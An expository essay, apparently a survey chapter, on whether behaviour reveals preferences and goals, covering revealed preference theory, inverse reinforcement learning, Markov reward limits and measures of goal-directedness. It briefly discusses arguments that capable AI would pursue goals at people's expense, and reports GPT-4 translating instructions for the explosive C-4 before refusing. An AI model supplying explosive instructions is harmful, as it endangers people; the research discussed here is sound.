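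Detailed preferences don't explain much by themselves either. Thoma imagines a child who has just swapped one card for another. If we ask why she picked the new card and she says "because I preferred it", we assume she is making fun of us. We wanted to know whether the card was prettier, completed a set or would help her win a game. Thoma concludes that mentalists gain nothing by treating the model's rankings as mental states. Economists can read the rankings as patterns of choice and use those patterns to infer the ordinary desires behind them.

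Beck replies that everyday ideas about desire need not fix the role of a preference. Some functionalists, including Fodor, let scientific theories fix the roles of mental states, and Beck suggests using economic theory for preferences. The drinker's preference would then be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings. It wouldn't matter that she is unaware of most of it, or that the part concerned with meetings does nothing on a quiet morning. Beck also cites Clarke's complaint that everyday desires are too vague to define causal roles. For instance, it is hard to say exactly what someone is disposed to do if she wants "the government" to do more about climate change.

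Thoma anticipated this kind of reply and objected that calling the whole mechanism a preference adds nothing to the explanation. Beck answers that this objection would count against every kind of preference, including those people form through careful deliberation.

Beck shows that functionalists don't have to equate preferences with everyday desires. But economic theory includes the claim that people choose what they prefer, which critics called a tautology. If the theory defines the causal role of preferences, that claim becomes part of the definition, and a state that didn't lead people to choose accordingly would not count as a preference.

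### The tautology within mentalism

Hausman defines preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank options, and subjective because they rank options as the chooser understands them. He argues that they must also be total because economists assume that preferences determine choices, so that someone who knows her options never takes one if she prefers another. If a woman's ranking left out her moral commitments, she might rank keeping a lost wallet above returning it, and return it anyway. To fit the economists' assumption, her ranking has to include those commitments.

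If a person's preference ranking includes everything that influences her choices except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do, it will match her choices whenever her beliefs are correct. "People choose what they prefer" is then nearly true by definition, even though preferences are mental states. The objection that choices are being used to explain themselves still fails, because an evaluation is not a choice. But the objection that the claim is true by definition applies to mentalists as well as behaviourists.

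Hausman himself accuses revealed preference theorists of making explanation trivial. If preferences ranked only the things people choose between, he says, the answer to every question of the form "Why did David choose x?" would be that David preferred it. He avoids this by saying that people also rank the consequences of their actions. A voter chooses how to mark her ballot but not who wins, yet her preference about who wins explains her vote. If we know how she ranks the possible results and how likely she thinks each would be, we can work out how she will vote.

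If preferences are defined by their causal role, explaining a choice by a preference is informative because it connects the choice to other preferences and to beliefs. Behaviourists answered the tautology objection in much the same way, by connecting one choice to a pattern of others. So mentalists don't avoid the objection just by treating preferences as mental states.

Hausman could also reply that the economists' assumptions are idealisations, not a definition. He accepts that people sometimes take an option that is good enough when a better one is available. If so, they don't always choose what they prefer. But this is hard to reconcile with a *total* ranking. Suppose someone rents a decent flat although she knows of a better one across town, because she is tired of looking. If her tiredness influenced her choice, a total ranking should take it into account, in which case she did choose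 what she preferred.

The answer depends on what "total" means. Hausman says both that a total ranking reflects every influence on choice apart from beliefs and constraints, and that it depends on all the considerations the chooser finds relevant. These descriptions imply different rankings for the man who always takes the option he wants least because of a fault in his make-up. The fault influences his choices, so on the first description he ranks the food he hates highest. But he doesn't regard the fault as a reason for eating anything, so on the second he prefers the soup and fails to choose it. "People choose what they prefer" is therefore either close to a truism or false of him, much as Kuran said of the claim that actions reveal preferences.

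The narrower meaning suits mentalists better, because it allows people's choices to differ from their preferences. It also requires evidence of what people find relevant, such as what they say about their reasons.

Hausman is not persuaded by Thoma's argument about coffee and tea. He says that every model leaves out some circumstances, whether it treats preferences as mental or behavioural. An economist who has watched the woman for weeks may still be surprised when she takes tea for a sore throat. Thoma replies that the best explanations of people's choices will cite partial evaluations, which concern particular aspects of the options, rather than total ones. "She had tea because she wanted to stay calm" is one such explanation. It isn't true by definition, because she could have wanted to stay calm and had coffee anyway.

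## Can every machine be described as pursuing a goal?

A shopper's purchases can refute the claim that she maximises utility, but only if an economist has first fixed the options and put some limits on the utility function. Without such limits, the same claim about a machine that follows a fixed rule is provably unfalsifiable, because we can always write down a utility function that the machine maximises perfectly, whatever the rule is.

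### A robot that fires at blue

The blogger Scott Alexander described a robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) that rolls forward, sweeps the scene with a camera, and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. If someone projects a blue hologram, the robot fires at the hologram and ignores the projector. If someone puts a colour-reversing lens over its camera, it fires at things that only look blue through the lens. These responses count against saying that the robot wants to get rid of blue things, and Alexander concludes that it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

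Yet the robot does maximise some utility function. Suppose that each second the camera registers either blue or no blue, and the robot either fires or waits. Its policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, is to fire at blue and otherwise wait. A history is a full record of what the camera registered and what the robot did. The utility function assigns 1 to a history if the robot followed its policy throughout, and 0 otherwise. Over three seconds there are 64 possible histories, and eight of them have a utility of 1, one for each sequence of camera readings. The robot always produces one of those eight, so it always gets the highest possible utility, whether or not there are holograms.

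The same construction works for any deterministic policy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance. A robot that can take its earlier readings into account could follow any of 16,384 deterministic policies over the three seconds, such as never firing, or firing only at every second blue thing. Each policy is the best one for its own utility function, so saying that the robot maximises some utility function rules out none of them. Similarly, an economist can make any choices consistent by including the menu in the description of each option.

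*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) reaches a similar result with a mathematical version of Dennett's idea. An observer attributes to a system both a goal and an environment it supposedly believes it is in. The attribution fits if no other policy would have a better chance of achieving the goal at least once in that environment. Every system fits some attribution, if only a trivial one, such as a goal it would achieve whatever it did. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a policy is better than every other for some attribution exactly when it is deterministic.

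Random policies are different. If a robot does best by tossing a coin to decide whether to fire or wait, it would do just as well by always firing. Systems with poor memories can be an exception. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway, but the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has passed one. He is certain to fail if he always turns off or never does, but if he tosses a coin at each exit, he succeeds one time in four, which is the best he can do.

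### Rewards that favour nothing

Engineers face the same problem when they try to infer goals from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to maximise the total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving. Listing everything a good driver does, with a weight for each item, would be exhausting, so engineers would rather infer the reward by watching people drive.

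Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Let R list the reward in each state, and let γ, between 0 and 1, be the factor that scales down a reward for each step of delay. Let Pπ be the table of probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and let Pa be the same table for an agent that takes action a. The value of each state, counting future rewards, is V = (I − γPπ)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when (Pπ − Pa)V ≥ 0 for every action a, which means that switching to another action for one step never leads, on average, to more valuable states.

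If every state has the same reward c, every state has the same value, c/(1 − γ). No action leads to a better state than any other, so every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the rewards that fit the observed policy. They favoured rewards under which that policy beats single-step departures from it by a wide margin, and penalised complicated rewards. These rules eliminate constant rewards, but the engineers choose them rather than deriving them from the behaviour.

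A reward can also be constant without looking like it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers a mouse that supposedly wants cheese, in a grid that contains none. No strategy will get the mouse any cheese, so all its strategies are optimal. If we called a system goal-directed whenever its behaviour was optimal for some goal, we would have to say this mouse was pursuing cheese no matter how it moved.

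### Does maximising utility mean pursuing a goal?

These trivial goals matter in a debate about advanced AI. Suppose a customer prefers soup to salad, salad to pie, and pie to soup, and would pay a penny to swap a dish for one she prefers. If she starts with salad, she pays to swap it for soup, then pie, then salad again. She ends up with the dish she started with, but three pennies poorer. Coherence arguments like this one are supposed to show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes do worse than it could have by its own standards. Some AI safety researchers concluded that a very capable AI system would maximise expected utility, and so would pursue goals, perhaps at our expense.

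Rohin Shah objected to the last step in "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior" (2018). Ronny Fernandez sets out Shah's reasoning in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*:

1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximises a utility function that rewards each twitch, but nobody would expect it to gather resources to twitch for longer. Shah does think people will probably build goal-directed AI, but he argues that this is a prediction about what people will want and how they will train their systems, which a theorem about utility can't establish.

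Fernandez accepts the argument but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) describes one in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that the pressure to be coherent pushes systems to become goal-directed. For example, if a delivery robot uses up fuel carrying a parcel from one depot to another and back again, correcting this fault will make it better at getting parcels somewhere.

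But going back and forth is a fault only if the robot, or its owner, cares where the parcel ends up and how much fuel is left. A robot whose utility function favours going back and forth has nothing to correct. The force Grace describes therefore acts on systems that already care about outcomes to some extent.

Other critics of Shah point to training. Engineers usually grade AI systems on results, so training tends to weed out policies that go in circles. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to pursue outcomes. It is also the kind of premise Shah said was missing, because it concerns how people make these systems.

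### Goals about outcomes

The claim that a machine maximises utility becomes testable if utility may depend only on outcomes. Suppose a robot finds a box in one of two rooms and always carries it to the other, though it could leave the box alone. If only the box's final position matters, moving it from the kitchen to the hall implies that the hall is at least as good as the kitchen, and moving it from the hall to the kitchen implies the reverse. The robot can therefore be maximising utility only if both rooms have the same utility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) excludes such uniform utility functions, because a system that ranks all outcomes equally has, in effect, no goals. Under that restriction, the robot's behaviour refutes the claim that it has a goal concerning only where the box ends up.

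Someone could still save the claim by counting whether the robot had moved the box as part of the outcome, unless the observer had fixed the outcomes beforehand.

The blue-seeing robot also fails a test of this kind. If it wanted as little blue in the world as possible, it would hit the projector when it could. We could say that it mistakes holograms for solid objects, but then we would be adjusting its beliefs to protect its supposed goal. Tony's walk to Bella Napoli raised the same difficulty for economists.

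### Rewards that ignore the past

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually also require a reward to be *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the present state and action (and perhaps the next state), not on earlier history. We can write such a reward for the blue-seeing robot by giving it 1 for firing when it sees blue and for waiting when it doesn't, and 0 for anything else. Any deterministic policy that ignores the past is optimal for some reward of this kind.

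A robot that fires at every second blue thing is harder to fit with a reward if its state records only what the camera sees now. When it sees blue, it sometimes fires and sometimes waits. Its policy can be optimal only if both actions are equally good in that state, but then firing every time it sees blue would earn just as much. So no Markov reward can make firing at every second blue thing the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate give the general rule in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when it consists of all the policies that keep to some list of permitted actions for each state. So no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

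In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that a designer cannot always choose such rewards so that all the policies they find acceptable earn the same and every other policy earns less. For example, no such reward works for the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the machine's position. If going north and going east are both optimal from every square, so is alternating between them, which the task forbids.

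In another of their examples, a robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall, and we want it to vacuum exactly one of them. Let x be the total reward it gains by vacuuming the kitchen, and y the total for the hall. The two acceptable policies must earn the same, so x = y. Vacuuming one room must earn more than vacuuming neither, so x > 0. It must also earn more than vacuuming both, so x > x + y = 2x, which is impossible for a positive number.

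Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. It checks a list of linear inequalities, much as Afriat's theorem does for purchases. They tested it on random sets of policies, 200 sets at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. This was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

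A designer can avoid some of these limits by adding information to the state. If the robot's state records whether it has already vacuumed the kitchen, the reward for vacuuming the hall can depend on that. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a fix of this kind for one of the counterexamples. But if the state includes the whole history, the trivial utility function is available again. Using several rewards at once has a similar effect. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that they can capture every set of deterministic policies except degenerate ones.

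These results limit what a designer can ask for, but they don't show that any one machine lacks a goal, since any single memoryless policy still fits some Markov reward. To test a claim about one machine's goal, we can hold the reward fixed and change the machine's surroundings, as economists do with prices. Suppose a robot's left button takes it to a charging station and its right button takes it to a cellar, and then an electrician swaps the wires. If the robot knows about the swap and still presses left, a reward that depends only on location fits its behaviour only if that reward is the same for both places. A reward for pressing left would still fit, so we have to restrict which rewards we allow as well as change the environment.

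### Maximiser, minimiser or neither

So far we have assumed that a machine with a goal is good at pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide a policy into a reward and a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. The blue-seeing robot's policy fits at least three combinations:

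- **A maximiser.** The reward is 1 for firing at blue and for waiting otherwise, and 0 for anything else. The planner picks the action with the most reward.
- **A minimiser.** The reward is the negative of the maximiser's. The planner picks the action with the least reward.
- **A planner that ignores rewards.** The reward is always 0, and the planner would produce the same policy whatever the reward was.

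All three predict the same actions in every situation, so we can't choose between them by watching the robot longer. In fact, any reward fits any policy if it is paired with a suitable planner. The minimiser is like the man who always takes the option he wants least.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the trivial combinations. They measure a combination's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes a million bits, and that converting a policy into one of the trivial combinations, or any combination back into a policy, never adds more than a thousand. No combination can take less than 999,000 bits, because running its planner on its reward produces the policy. The trivial combinations take at most 1,001,000 bits, so they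 are always among the simplest.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the correct combination is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the problem of the minimiser doesn't depend on it, because putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of any combination. So Dennett's test of length can show that a goal summarises a system's behaviour well, but it can't distinguish that goal from its opposite if we also allow perverse planners.

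A behaviourist could reply that "maximises R" and "minimises minus R" describe the same fact, just as a loss of £5 is a profit of minus £5. That seems right for the blue-seeing robot. It is harder to accept for a person being helped by an AI assistant, because the assistant needs to know whether to bring him soup or keep it away from him. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly the assistant could do if it can't tell which reward is his. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward for which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have for any reward.

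Looking inside the agent may help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. She has a strong hand and calls. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence to mean that he will. If her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below one half, she seems to want to flatter him. But we have to know which parts of the procedure represent cards and chances, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

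In this example, a behaviourist could learn as much by letting Alice see Bob's cards, since the two procedures would then probably lead to different choices. Such a test wouldn't answer the general result, which assumes that we already know what the agent would do in every situation.

### Which assumptions would break the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonably rational, and that we can't get these assumptions from observation alone. They think people must already share such assumptions, because we often agree about what someone else wants.

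Revealed preference theory assumes that the agent is fully rational. This assumption excludes the minimiser and the planner that ignores rewards, but still allows many rewards, including constant ones. A common alternative is to assume that agents are noisily rational, or *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning they choose an option of reward R with a probability proportional to exp(βR), where β measures how reliably they pick better options. Suppose β is 1 and a customer takes soup 60 percent of the time, salad 30 percent and pie 10 percent. Her reward for soup must then exceed that for salad by ln 2, or about 0.69, and her reward for salad must exceed that for pie by ln 3, or about 1.10. We can infer from her mistakes how much she prefers one dish to another, which we couldn't do if she always took soup.

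The direction of her preferences still depends on assuming that β is positive. If β were −1, the same percentages would imply that she likes pie best.

The agent may also still be learning what it likes, as when someone tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer in such cases. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, she can at most learn which option is best, and no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is. If she assumes that the learner is Boltzmann-rational and that his estimates of the rewards converge on the truth, she can recover the rewards themselves, once she fixes their sum.

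Observers also need assumptions about beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that behaviour alone doesn't determine both an agent's preferences and its beliefs. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. Even then, behaviour may not determine the rewards. A noisy version of the blue-seeing robot has four unknown rewards, for firing and for waiting in each of two states, but its policy has only two numbers, the probabilities of firing in each state. If we set the reward for waiting to 0 in both states, we can calculate the other two rewards, but setting it to other values would give different answers. Instead of making this arbitrary choice, we can watch the agent in two sufficiently different environments, which determines the rewards up to a constant. *A Survey of Reinforcement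 Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that observers need noise of a known kind, extra environments or other restrictions to narrow a wide range of possible rewards.

A restricted hypothesis can be wrong, and sometimes we can test it directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers agents who lose some utility by attending more closely to their surroundings, and who then maximise expected utility given what they noticed. It gives linear inequalities that an agent's actions satisfy if and only if they fit this description, so an agent whose actions violate them is not maximising utility in this way.

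Even if we know a system's goal and assume it is competent, we may not be able to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned how well two treatments work. Treatment A succeeds for three patients in five and treatment B for two in five. The AI must now treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. It may have learned a model of the disease on which A will succeed for four in five of these patients and B for one in five. But another model fits the same data, and on that model A will succeed for only two in five and B for four in five. Nothing the AI has done so far shows which model it has learned, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

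Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out at least one action in the new setting. The condition is more likely to hold if the new circumstances were already common where the system learned. When it does, the assumption that the system is competently pursuing a known goal yields a prediction that could fail, because the system might take an action the observer has ruled out.

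## Can successful prediction separate real goals from trivial ones?

A utility function that rewards a machine for doing exactly what it does fits any deterministic machine, but it adds nothing to a description of the machine's rule. Dennett dismissed the lectern's supposed desire to stay put for the same reason. Several researchers have since turned his answer into calculations of a system's *predictive gain*, which is how much better we predict its behaviour by assuming a goal than by using a rival description. They have to choose the rival description and the goals to consider.

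### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses two kinds of description. A device description gives the output for each input, while an agent description gives a goal, and we have to work out which outputs would achieve it.

They discuss three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. For a thermostat, "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. The Go-playing network in DeepMind's program AlphaGo only reacts to the position on the board, but a device description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, so "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description.

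Let A be the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, taken together, and let D be its probability under the device descriptions. If we start with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is A/(A + D), by Bayes' rule. We can favour simple descriptions by giving a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ.

Orseau and colleagues tried a small version of this on a triangle that moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some rate. Each device description is a rule for how the triangle moves, given its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these two inputs, so there are about 281 trillion possible rules.

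When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were over 900 to one that it was an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, though it could also be described as wanting to avoid walls. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then switched to another looked like a device until the researchers allowed agents to change their goals.

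The calculation compares only the descriptions we give it. For 100 random moves, it gave a 92 percent probability that the triangle was a device. But treating all four directions as equally likely would have predicted those moves better than either kind of description did.

McGregor and colleagues think their result about deterministic policies poses a challenge for this approach, since the agent descriptions could include one for any deterministic device. We can answer the challenge with the weights for simplicity. To specify the goal of following a certain rule, we have to specify the rule, which takes about as many bits as describing a device that follows it. Attributing a trivial goal to the device therefore makes our description little or no shorter.

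The weights cause a different problem if we allow every possible device. One such device is a program that works out the best way to pursue a goal and then acts on it. If that program takes c bits, any agent description has a device version only c bits longer, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for the time they take to compute their outputs as well. But agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time planning takes, so this could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals, which the observer must also choose.

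### The mouse and the cheese

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use random choice as the rival description. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal, well or badly, than by guessing at random.

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. It sees where the cheese is, and 80 percent of the time it goes that way. We want to know how directed the mouse is towards a goal that gives a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

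1. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, we find the most random policy that achieves it. This way we assume nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. These policies go towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), where β measures how reliably they pick the better option.
2. We choose the policy that best predicts the mouse. Here β is ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8.
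3. We take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's moves: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. We subtract the same quantity for random guessing, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, the best prediction is certain and correct, so the average logarithm is 0 and the score is 0.69. In bits, the two scores are about 0.28 and 1 per move. Sending someone a record of 100 of the first mouse's moves would take about 28 fewer bits if we assumed that it usually goes for the cheese, not counting the bits needed to state that assumption.

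The general formula for a policy π and a utility function U is

MEG(π) = max over p of E_π[ Σ_D ( ln p(D | o) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here D ranges over the system's decisions, o is what it observes before each one, and n is the number of options it then has. E_π means the average when the system follows π. For each average utility the system could achieve under U, there is a most random policy that achieves it, and p can be any of these policies.

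MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure:

- Adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any number except zero, does not change the score.
- The score lies between zero and the sum of ln n over all the decisions. Uniformly random choice scores zero. A policy gets the maximum if it is the only best policy for the utility function, or the only worst one.
- If the system's decisions cannot affect the utility, the score is zero.

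Without the property about multiplying, the units of utility would matter. If we had fixed β at 1, we would expect the mouse to go for the cheese 88 percent of the time with utilities of 1 and −1, but 98 percent of the time with utilities of 2 and −2, although both pairs express the same preference.

Multiplying by a negative number doesn't change the score either. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, so the measure does not distinguish a maximiser from a minimiser. MacDermott and colleagues say we could fix this by making the score negative for a system that does worse than chance. That would be reasonable for most mice, but it assumes that a system with a goal tends to achieve it. The fix would give the wrong sign for the man who always takes the option he wants least.

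Goals that a system can't affect score zero, which helps rule out trivial goals. If every policy has the same average utility, the most random policy with that utility is to choose uniformly at random. This is also the baseline for comparison, so it can't improve on the baseline's predictions. The lectern scores zero because it has only one option, and ln 1 is zero.

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that behavioural definitions are too permissive. Besides the mouse in a grid with no cheese, they imagine a stone that can't move, and a mouse in a grid where a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

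These examples don't refute MEG, which gives zero in all three cases. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this for the missing cheese, but reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so every mouse is equally directed towards the cheese. That is true, but the score they share is zero, which is what we should want when nothing a mouse does is evidence that it is after cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure about the black hole, since the mouse's choice does affect where it goes. But if both routes are worth the same to the mouse, every policy has the same average utility, so the score is again zero.

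### Which goals should we allow?

We often don't know which utility function to test. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score that any function in some class achieves. Scale doesn't matter, so if the class contains every utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, we need to check only three cases: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

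A wider class can change the result completely. There are four deterministic rules that the mouse could follow, and their scores depend on what we allow utility to depend on:

| Rule | Getting the cheese | Direction moved | Direction moved and where the cheese is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
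| Always right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Every rule gets the maximum score in the last column, as would any deterministic policy. If utility can depend directly on what the system observes and does, the class of utility functions includes a trivial one that rewards the system for following its own policy. Only that policy is optimal for this function, so it gets the maximum score.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to exclude such functions, and that theirs can do so by letting utility depend only on other variables, such as the state of the environment. For example, they think we would learn little by measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They also mention penalising complicated utility functions, which is closer to the approach of Orseau and colleagues.

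Leaving actions out of the utility function doesn't always rule out trivial goals. The mouse that always goes left ends up on the left, so it gets the maximum score for the goal of being there, even though this utility function depends only on the mouse's position. Random choice is an easy baseline to beat. If we compared the goal with a description of the mouse as a device instead, the goal would have no advantage, because "it always goes left" predicts the same moves and is at least as short.

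MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff, a goal and a wind that sometimes pushes the system off course. They enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size. The score with respect to the actual reward fell from 37.8 for one square to 18.9 for four, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at it. But when they searched for the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like a policy for reaching only those squares.

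The researchers also measured policies that sometimes moved at random. With one random move in ten, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward but 26.1 for the best utility function they found. This is probably because MEG treats serious mistakes as less likely than minor ones, whereas these policies were equally likely to go wrong anywhere. So a high score shows that *some* goal in the class predicts the behaviour well, but not necessarily the goal the policy was designed for.

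McGregor and colleagues ask which goals and beliefs we could consistently attribute to a system, whether or not it is really an agent, and how the attribution should change as the system learns more. They call this the "as-if" approach, and they don't try to rank the goals. Suppose a robot needs to succeed at least once. Nine times out of ten it succeeds on its first step and enters room X, where pressing button A would bring another success. Otherwise it fails and enters room Y, where only button B works. It can't tell the rooms apart. It should press B even though it is probably in X, because if it is in X, it has already succeeded. We can therefore describe it as updating its beliefs on the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution fits the robot, updating it this way always gives another that fits, provided that the robot has no limits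 on memory or other resources.

But this kind of consistency doesn't rule out trivial goals. We can say that a robot believes it will lose all hope of success if it ever departs from its actual policy, and this attribution will fit at every later step. McGregor and colleagues admit that they have no way to say which attributions are better, and that this leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others.

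### What if the outcome were guaranteed?

Two goals can also predict behaviour equally well because they coincide in every situation we have seen. CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin, which is normally at the far right of each level. Researchers trained a system on such levels. From its behaviour there, we can't tell whether it is trying to get the coin or to reach the end.

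Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose testing for intention by changing the situation. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had another action guaranteed the same outcome. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

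This definition refers to what Bob believes and wants, but Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. We guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the system they had trained, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. A system trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

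Sometimes an agent has several reasons for an action. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, but would not give for any one of these reasons alone. We then have to look for the smallest set of outcomes that changes her behaviour when we guarantee them all. Checking every set is impractical for most real systems.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it, whatever changes we make to its environment, and departs from an alternative only when it gains by doing so. They think OpenAI's language model GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, GPT-4 advised chewing the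 aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

The same test gave a bad result in another conversation. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made it obvious what the instructions were for. Because it did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4, we can't tell which of its effects led to the refusal. The test requires changes that affect only the outcome in question, and these are hard to make when the system's environment consists of text.

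### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for goals in a system's internal workings. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from a behavioural definition. Suppose we generate some policies at random, and others by choosing random rewards and finding nearly optimal policies for them. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it. Xu and Rivera also consider *sparse* rewards, which come from only a few states, because a system has to plan ahead to collect them.

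In a simple environment, the researchers trained a classifier to tell random policies from optimal ones. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed put. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems. They trained some versions on every word-piece of each text and others on only one or ten random word-pieces per text. A classifier given only the models' internal activity could separate these versions, even when the researchers repeated the training with different maths problems.

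This shows that the training left a trace the classifier could detect, but not that the trace was a goal. Training on one word-piece per text only loosely resembles a sparse reward, and the model trained this way doesn't obviously plan further ahead.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can find goals this way, because systems with the same goal may work quite differently inside. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its weights. This doesn't directly contradict Xu and Rivera's experiment, which used a network's activity instead of its weights and tried to identify how it had been trained, not for which task. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while representing it only as something yellow.

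Looking inside a system may be more useful for finding out what it believes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, text maps of grids and told it to reach a goal square. The model did worse on larger and more maze-like grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. It was also drawn to keys that had no use. In one kind of grid, it picked up such a key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong moves there were towards the key.

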